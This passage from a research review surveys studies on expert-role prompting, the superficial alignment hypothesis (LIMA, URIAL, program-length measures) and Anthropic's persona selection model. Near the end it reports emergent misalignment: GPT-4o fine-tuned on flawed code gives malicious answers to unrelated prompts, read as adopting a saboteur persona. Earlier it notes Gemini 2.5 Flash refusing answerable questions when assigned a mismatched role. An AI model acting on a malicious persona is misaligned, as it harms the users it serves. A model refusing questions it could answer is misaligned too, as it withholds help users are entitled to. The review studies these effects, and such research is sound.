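They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an already post-trained model, on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%. The improvement may partly reflect a shortcut, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

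### Expert roles in chat models

Users began telling chatbots to act as experts soon after ChatGPT's release, and some early research supported the practice. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski et al., 2023) reported better answers when a model took the role of an expert in the relevant subject. But as *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) points out, that study did not test the models without a role, so the right role may have helped or the wrong roles may have hurt.

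Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had a language model write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each question. For a question about the effects of deforestation, the expert might be an environmental scientist well known for work on ecosystems. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the answers that GPT-3.5 gave in these roles. These answers were also longer, averaging 138 words instead of 108, and a judge may prefer a longer answer even if it is no more accurate.

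Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on models from four families and found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tested nine chat models on 27 sets of questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. The clearest gains came when another model read the question and chose a narrow role, such as an expert in Minoan civilization. These roles may have helped by indicating what the question was about. Matching the expert's field to the question made little difference, and each extra level of education in a role added only 0.7 percentage points on average.

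Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. The worst-case figure overstates the typical effect because it uses the most harmful of several names or colours for each set of questions.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and low-knowledge roles on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions included all 198 from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. Another 300 came from the engineering, law and chemistry sections of MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question.

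Each model answered every question 25 times under each of 12 prompts. One prompt assigned no role, eight assigned the role of a world-class expert in a particular field, and the other three assigned the role of a layperson, a young child, or a 4-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain was about 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of a young child, which the researchers regard as a quirk of that model. With so many comparisons, the gain could also be due to chance. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's.

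For five of the six models Basil and colleagues tested, no expert role significantly improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and they counted nine significant drops. Five expert roles improved the accuracy of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a gain of 8.9 points for the engineering expert, while the toddler and layperson roles lowered it. Across the study, low-knowledge roles tended to reduce accuracy more when they implied greater ignorance.

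When given a role in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 42% of trials, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These refusals show that the model was following the role, but they are little evidence of whether it could have answered correctly.

Basil and colleagues' standing instructions described the model as "a very intelligent assistant" even when they assigned it no role, so the baseline may already have included some of the benefit of an expert role.

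### When expert roles lower accuracy

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) studied six fairly small open models and wrote each role at three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a prompt of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompt and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone, but accuracy also fell in the other four models for which they report full results.

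| Model | No role | Matching role | Average of all 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Except for Qwen2.5-7B, the models lost about as much from a matching role as from an average one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

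Roles worked better on tasks where presentation or caution matters. On MT-Bench, where another language model marks answers out of 10, long expert prompts raised scores for writing, role-play, extracting information from text (by 0.65) and science (by 0.60), but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. On another test, giving a model the role of safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53% to 71%.

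The MT-Bench gains are not very reliable, because each category has only ten questions. Mistral-7B's average fell from 8.74 to 7.16 when it was given matching roles. Without a role, it correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totaling at least 3 is 35/36. In the role of a mathematician, it counted nine combinations that total less than 3, when there is only one.

The two R1-Distill models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Their MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science rose when the prompt gave them almost any role. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's coding score rose from 5.70 to 6.30 with the matching role and to 6.13 with the average role. Hu and colleagues think the extra text, whatever expertise it described, triggered the reasoning habits the models had learned from R1. The same roles lowered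 both models' accuracy on MMLU.

### Newer models and open-ended tasks

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had assigned the chatbot a role, and ran each request with and without the role. A language model then marked both responses against the same checklist, which did not mention the role.

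Roles added expert depth, such as attention to trade-offs and unusual cases. The score for depth rose by 18 to 20 points for the four Qwen3.5 models, 11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. Longer answers did not explain these gains. The score for correct claims about the subject fell by 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 9 for the largest Qwen3.5 model, with the other models in between. A language model judged both depth and correctness.

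Every model became worse at following precise instructions, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a particular file format, with accuracy falling by 17 to 30 points. A program checked whether the models followed the instructions, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. With an assigned role, the answers sounded more expert but were less clear, and there was little overall gain. Roles worked best for requests for advice and for questions about medicine and psychology, but leaving them out worked better for explaining concepts in finance, law, science and technology.

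### Why novice roles hurt more than expert roles help

One explanation is that post-training has already moved chat models close to the skilled end of their range. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that experts are right 90% of the time and laypeople 20%, but that the model now gives experts 95% of the weight. It is then right 86.5% of the time. A prompt that raises the experts' weight to 100% improves accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, while one that gives laypeople 95% of the weight lowers it by 63. Similarly, in normal chess games, adding Karvonen's skill vector helped a little and subtracting it hurt a lot.

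This explanation fits the results of Basil and colleagues reasonably well. It also fits co-author Lennart Meincke's remark, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, that personas matter less now than people assumed when language models first came out. But it predicts that expert roles will have very little effect, so it can't explain why they sometimes do harm.

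The asymmetry may also have a simpler cause. A model that can answer a question correctly can still answer it wrongly when told to act like a 4-year-old, but no role can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, and an instruction to act like a 4-year-old is partly an instruction to answer badly. The drop is therefore consistent with both views of post-training and doesn't show that the model had been imitating an expert before.

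Another possibility is that the word "expert" is a better signal of style than of accuracy. People who call themselves world-class experts are not necessarily right more often than people who don't. If they aren't, a good predictor should follow the word with confident, technical prose but much the same answers. The results on open-ended tasks support this, as does the extra length that Xu and colleagues found. The arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues also support it, since a cue can indicate truthfulness only if the two went together in the training data.

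Style can't explain the losses on MMLU, however. For that test, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model didn't write any prose.

Distraction explains those losses better. Roles unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy about as much as matching ones, and longer descriptions lowered it more than short ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing, when the prompt described a helpful assistant without mentioning any particular expertise. Even removing the model's usual standing instructions, without adding a role, lowered its overall MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%. The harm from irrelevant names and colours and the failures to follow precise instructions also fit this explanation.

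But distraction alone doesn't explain why low-knowledge roles did more harm than expert roles in *Playing Pretend*. The layperson prompt was shorter than the expert prompts, so it should have distracted the models less. All three explanations probably apply. Chat models have little to gain from an expert role, the role changes their style, and the extra text sometimes distracts them.

### Tests on base models

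Chat models are a poor test of the elicitation view. It predicts that expert cues recover much of what post-training adds, but chat models already have those gains. Expert cues have more room to improve a base model. The Professor Smith prompt changed GPT-3's performance only modestly, which is evidence against a large effect, although the prompt told the professor to decline when unsure, and this may have suppressed some correct answers.

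Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether mentioning an expert translator in the prompt improved translation from French by two sizes of GPT-3. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger model scored 18.7 with their reproduction of OpenAI's original prompt without examples. It scored 32.9 when the prompt introduced a "masterful French translator", which was better than the original format with ten examples. But it scored 33.3 with a plain layout that used the labels "French:" and "English:", so most of the gain came from making the task clear. The smaller model did score higher with the translator (26.5) than with the plain labels (23.5).

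Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web addresses as cues. They trained one 1.6-billion-parameter base model in the ordinary way and another with each document's web address placed before the text for the first 90% of training, so that the second model could learn which sites carry what kind of text. They then tested both models with addresses suited to each task, some of them invented.

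The web addresses raised average accuracy over ten tests from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model and from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses. The ordinary model also produced less toxic writing when Gao and colleagues began its text with Wikipedia's address. The addresses therefore changed this model's manner of writing more than its accuracy, as the average-persona view predicts.

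For the model trained with addresses, an address in the prompt had a larger effect when the prompt contained no example questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model's accuracy was 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. On average over four tests, the trivia site's address raised accuracy by 3.5 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.7.

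Chat models show the opposite asymmetry, as one would expect if a base model starts in the middle of its range and a chat model near the top. The evidence is limited, though, because each test had only 1,000 questions, and a trivia site in the prompt may help by suggesting a quiz format as well as knowledgeable writers.

A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training, using the same questions and three openings of equal length. One opening would be by a skilled writer, one by an unskilled writer, and one would be neutral, and none would contain facts relevant to the questions. If chat models already imitate fairly skilled writers, the skilled opening should help the base model much more than the chat model. If expertise is mainly a matter of style, the skilled opening should change the wording of both models' answers but not their accuracy. If extra text distracts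 the models, the neutral opening should lower accuracy as much as the other two.

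## The superficial alignment hypothesis, from LIMA to a measured version

Developers can show a base model a few good answers, by fine-tuning on them or putting them in the prompt, instead of telling it that an expert is writing. If a few answers are enough to produce a good assistant, most of the assistant's ability must have come from pre-training. Researchers tested this idea first with human raters, then with mathematics problems, and most recently by counting how many bits of information it takes to adapt a model to a task.

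### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The questions were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. For example, the researchers dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and began many of their own by acknowledging the question.

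The researchers called the model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means turning a base model into a useful assistant. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with an early Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged half to be excellent and six to be failures.

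The researchers assembled the 1,000 examples to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they defined in the same paper. It holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users, out of the many kinds of text it can already produce. They reasoned that if this were true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and they took LIMA's results as strong support.

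Two further experiments supported the idea. The first fine-tuned a smaller model on more and more Stack Exchange answers. The model's helpfulness ratings stopped improving, even with 16 times as much data, but better answers and more varied questions did raise them. The second added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, which had contained only single questions and answers. Across ten test conversations, LIMA's failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are hardly enough to teach a model to hold a conversation, so the ability was probably latent.

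All of this is consistent with the average-persona view. LIMA learned from good forum contributors and a team of researchers, and a model that merely imitated such people would also produce answers that raters like. By Bayes' rule, a thousand examples are more than enough to shift probability toward these writers. The raters' preferences are also weak evidence of how well LIMA could solve a hard problem, because a rater may prefer a clear and friendly answer without checking whether it is correct.

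### Assistants made with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 questions. At each token, they gave the base version of the same model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the chat model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. It was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they became rarer as an answer went on.

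These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong. The base model was also given the chat model's answer up to each token. The result therefore shows that the base model could often continue a good answer, but it doesn't show that the base model would have started one.

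To test whether prompting could match fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers, 1,011 tokens in all. They tested it on 1,000 questions, and OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2-70B's average rose from 3.33 with a plain prompt to 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its chat version. Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its fine-tuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44, but Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its fine-tuned version, 4.33 against 4.47.

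About two fifths of Llama-2-70B's gain came from safety, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. One of the prompt's three sample answers was a polite refusal to help torture a friend, so this gain is unsurprising. But factual accuracy also rose, from 3.78 to 4.65, though the prompt contained hardly any facts that could have helped. Lin and colleagues found that the open models remained weak at mathematics and coding even with URIAL, and wrote that these tasks may still require fine-tuning.

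Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, which scores the answers to a first request and a follow-up separately, each out of 10.

| Model | First request, URIAL | First request, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
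| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first request, the prompt matched or beat post-training only for Llama-2-70B and one version of Mistral-7B, both of which were in the original study. The gap was much larger on follow-ups because URIAL's samples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more samples without follow-ups stopped helping after 10 to 30.

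They also found that a base model needs less help than people often assume. With a temperature of 0 and a penalty for repetition, a plain Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first requests, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of 0 throughout, so the temperature doesn't explain their gains. But when people sample from a base model at a high temperature, many of the errors they see come from the sampling rather than a lack of ability, as in the chess experiments.

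The three sample answers worked almost as well without their questions (6.94) as with them (6.99). When Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, below that of the base model alone. The samples seem to work mainly by showing the model what a good answer looks like.

### Recovering a chat model's answers

A base model with a prompt might score as well as a chat model while giving quite different answers, so *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the content of the answers, using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of open-ended questions. A chat model's long answer tended to combine useful points that the base model made only across several shorter answers, and to leave out the irrelevant ones. Post-training had made the answers more alike without removing much useful information.

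Lake and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat model's answers by prompting the base model. To measure the similarity of two answers, they divided the number of distinct words the answers share by the number that appear in either, ignoring word endings. Two answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on one set of questions and 0.36 on the other. With the best prompts, the similarity between the base model's answers and the chat model's reached 0.33 and 0.31. They concluded that post-training captures the useful part of what a base model does but does not extend it.

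The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than these figures suggest. The best prompts included a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce, so they supplied some of the content. The base model's figures also come from the closest of five attempts, while the chat model's are averages over all pairs of answers. And the study used questions with no single correct answer, such as who was the greatest woman in history, so it provides little evidence about skills like mathematics, where post-training might add more.

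### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong. One was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A typical problem says that someone sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The researchers fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

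P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the number of examples would multiply accuracy by 1.15, and ten times as many would multiply it by 1.58. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but it had not done so within the range they tested. They saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of problems that the base models were unlikely to have seen in pre-training.

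They had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to see what the extra examples changed. Formatting errors, such as failing to break the problem into the expected steps, had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. *LIMA*'s claim therefore seems right about format but not about reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division in a one-billion-parameter model, which learned the format from a minimal set of examples and improved its reasoning during later reinforcement learning.

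Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions *LIMA* had given its judges, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's 0.24%. A model can therefore do much worse at a task and still win most comparisons, so LIMA's good results against GPT-4 are poor evidence that those two models were similarly capable.

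In another experiment, on new knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One was about a fact in the news item, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023. The harder one required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned to answer such two-step questions about older facts. When the prompt contained the relevant news item, the base model answered 34% of the harder questions correctly and the fine-tuned version answered 71%.

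The researchers took this as a sign that post-training can teach a model to use new information. But the base model also got only 49% of the direct questions right, even though it just had to repeat a name from the prompt. It probably didn't understand what kind of reply was wanted. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, which are unrelated to these questions, raised the score on the harder ones from 34% to 48%. Over a third of the improvement may therefore come from learning to act as an assistant, and the rest could come from either elicitation or teaching.

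### Elicitation that isn't superficial

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for open models, agrees that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, but he rejects the word "superficial". His 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and can gain more speed that way than from the next year's chassis. Lambert's own team raised a model's average test score from 35 to 48 by improving the post-training while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

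Lambert objects to the idea that post-training only affects format. A base model can learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, and then scores higher on many reasoning tests. In one sense this is a change of style, but it also changes what the model can work out. Abreu and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale, where their model answered far more two-step questions correctly after writing down the intermediate name. So even if post-training only selected a format, that could greatly affect ability.

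He also grants that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks that eliciting existing ones is much more efficient. He thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is really new, and considers it safer to assume that it appeared in pre-training.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a stricter position, that pre-training sets the true ceiling and that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability the model never acquired. This is true by definition, since only an existing ability can be elicited, but it leaves open whether post-training can add a new one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model that had seen only error-free mathematics solutions in pre-training did not learn to correct errors in post-training unless that training lasted about as long as pre-training. If missing skills usually take this much training to add, a large gain from a little training is good evidence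 that the model already had the skill.

### Defining the hypothesis by program length

Much of this dispute comes from vague terms. *LIMA* never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", and supporters of its hypothesis measured different things, such as the number of examples, the number of changed parameters or the length of a prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring all of these in bits.

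They start with a task, T, which consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. In GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A computer program P that answers the problems has an average score on the task. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

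C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

For a target of 90% on GSM8K, this program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Next, suppose the program can use a trained model, whose parameters θ don't count towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

The program now only has to get the model to do the task. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information that the model contains about the task at that score:

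I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough to get a high score from a pre-trained model. The tasks have to be complex because a short program can do a simple one, such as adding two numbers, without the model, so its length would not be evidence about the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can find at each program length and leave readers to judge the curve, without setting a threshold for "short" or "high".

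This definition answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. A model may need only a few hundred bytes to reach 70% but far more to reach 90%. The hypothesis then holds for the lower target, even though further examples keep helping.

### How the researchers measured length

No procedure can calculate the shortest program in general. The researchers therefore built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Every program is a script in the Python programming language together with whatever data it needs, and standard software libraries don't count. They tried three kinds of data, which correspond to three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis:

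- a prompt, as in URIAL;
- a set of training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before answering, as with LIMA;
- a set of additional parameters, which researchers have trained beforehand and the program adds to the model.

The program stores prompts and examples in compressed form and uses the model to decompress them. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log2(p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Apart from the units, this is the same loss that pre-training minimizes. Text therefore takes fewer bits the better the model already predicts it. This suits the purpose, because an example that contains nothing new to the model should add little to the count.

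The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. For instance, the additional parameters might take up a megabyte even if the researchers needed a much larger set of examples to train them. A short program therefore shows that a model needs little information to do a task, but not that developers could have found that information easily.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related measure, which counts the bits of useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. The paper treats a low count as a sign of elicitation and a high count as a sign of teaching.

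### What a few hundred bytes can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For their main results, they used each model from the end of the first stage of pre-training. With no examples or other help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), Olmo3-32B solved 72.2%.

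Most of those bits were probably code. The Python script for the prompting methods alone takes up 3,704 bits. Most of the shortest programs used prompting, and if this one did too, its compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. That is far too little to contain a method for solving word problems, let alone the answers, so nearly everything the model used to solve them must have come from pre-training.

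Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows rules such as avoiding commas, all three models needed programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

Further gains on GSM8K required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph. That program is about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Even the longest programs did not do much better. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and additional parameters at the longest.

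Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used the curves to answer another objection. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes made a base model's answers safer but left it well behind the post-trained model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that this method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that they saw no reason to restrict the term to one layer. Their reply seems right, since a short prompt can do much more without changing any layer.

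### Before and after post-training

The researchers then compared three versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B: one with random parameters, one from the end of the first pre-training stage, and the finished assistant. With random parameters, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits (600 kilobytes) long. For SmolLM3, the score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits (6 gigabytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the models' scores very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach.

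The researchers stress that all of these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist. The figure for SmolLM3 is probably far too high. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to about 48 billion bits, so this program is essentially a new copy of the model. The researchers put the compressed GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the fine-tuning should get much the same result at less than a thousandth of the length. The drop from gigabytes to kilobytes therefore exaggerates what post-training did.

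A second caveat is that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. A model already trained on such problems needs little further help with them, whether the training brought out an old skill or taught a new one. Post-training may simply have moved information from the program into the model's parameters.

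Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times as many as LIMA used. Between the first stage of training and post-training, the models also went through mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of what looks like the effect of post-training must therefore come from mid-training.

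SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose, from 58.4% before mid-training and post-training to 82.8% after them. None of the programs scored above 58.4% with the earlier version, not even those that retrained the whole model on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples. If the earlier version could easily have reached 82.8%, one of these programs should have come closer. The gain looks more like teaching than elicitation, although the researchers may have missed a better program.

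### Format, skill and the human ceiling

The results for short programs don't have this problem, since they come from models that had no mid-training or post-training. They are strong evidence that a base model's default score can be far below what it can reach. It is less clear why the default score is so low.

One likely reason is the format of the answers. Lin and colleagues observed that a base model often responds to a question by repeating it, inventing more questions or adding background. A test scored on the final number marks all of these as wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem. In such cases the base model may be imitating a worksheet, which contains questions and no answers, rather than someone who is bad at mathematics.

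Test conditions can greatly affect even a post-trained model's score. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning that changed only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. But the paper also lists results from another team's set-up, where the same model scored 88.2% before this training and 91.8% after it. The gain was therefore 15 points in one set-up and 3.6 in the other. The paper adds that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

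Format can explain why Olmo3-32B scored so low without help, but not how it then solved 72.2% of the problems, because a model that couldn't do the arithmetic would still give wrong answers, even in the right format. By the definition used here, the ability was latent. The short program may have changed the kind of document the model was writing more than the skill of the person it was imitating.

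GSM8K can't show whether that person was an expert. Most educated adults can solve its problems, so a model that imitated a typical careful adult would also do well once it understood that it was supposed to answer. The result therefore rules out only a crude version of the average-persona view, in which a base model's default performance is the best it can do. It doesn't rule out Karpathy's version, in which a model's limit is the skill of the people who write the example answers. To test that version, researchers would need problems that those people cannot solve.

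## The persona selection model and what it says about competence

A few hundred bytes can change what kind of document a base model writes, and post-training may similarly determine whose words the model writes. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, call this account the persona selection model and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation a chatbot writes. There is good evidence for this account, but most of it concerns the Assistant's personality, not its skill.

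### The Assistant as a character

When a base model continues a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", it spreads its probability over many possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence that shifts probability towards the characters who would have given the answer in that example. A range of characters remains after post-training, so chance and the conversation can affect which Assistant appears. The researchers recommend predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

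They don't claim that this explains everything a chatbot does. A model sometimes drops the character or plays it badly. They also allow that post-training can teach a model new things. Nobody in the pre-training data knows the syntax that Claude uses to call software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training. They explain this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. The persona selection model could therefore be right about the Assistant's character even if many of the Assistant's skills were new.

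### Bad code and bad character

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended the experiment.

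Insecure code by itself therefore isn't enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer. Someone who slips flaws into a program without being asked may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and Marks and colleagues think that training on such code makes these characters more probable. They explain another of Betley's results in the same way. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

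Training on flawed programs might lead the model to imitate a bad person instead of a bad programmer, even though careless programmers far outnumber saboteurs. A careless programmer often gets things right, so a long run of flawed programs points to a saboteur, who almost never does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model starts with 90% of the weight on competent programmers, who introduce an unrequested flaw 1% of the time; 9.9% on careless ones, who do so 20% of the time; and 0.1% on saboteurs, who do so 90% of the time. After one flawed example, Bayes' rule gives the careless programmers 67% of the weight and the saboteurs 3%. After three, the two groups have almost equal weight. After six, the saboteurs have 99%.

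With different numbers, the careless programmers would remain the most likely personas for longer. Marks and colleagues also applied their model to these results after the fact, so it might have seemed to fit even if training on insecure code had only made GPT-4o sloppy.

### Wrong answers as evidence of latent knowledge

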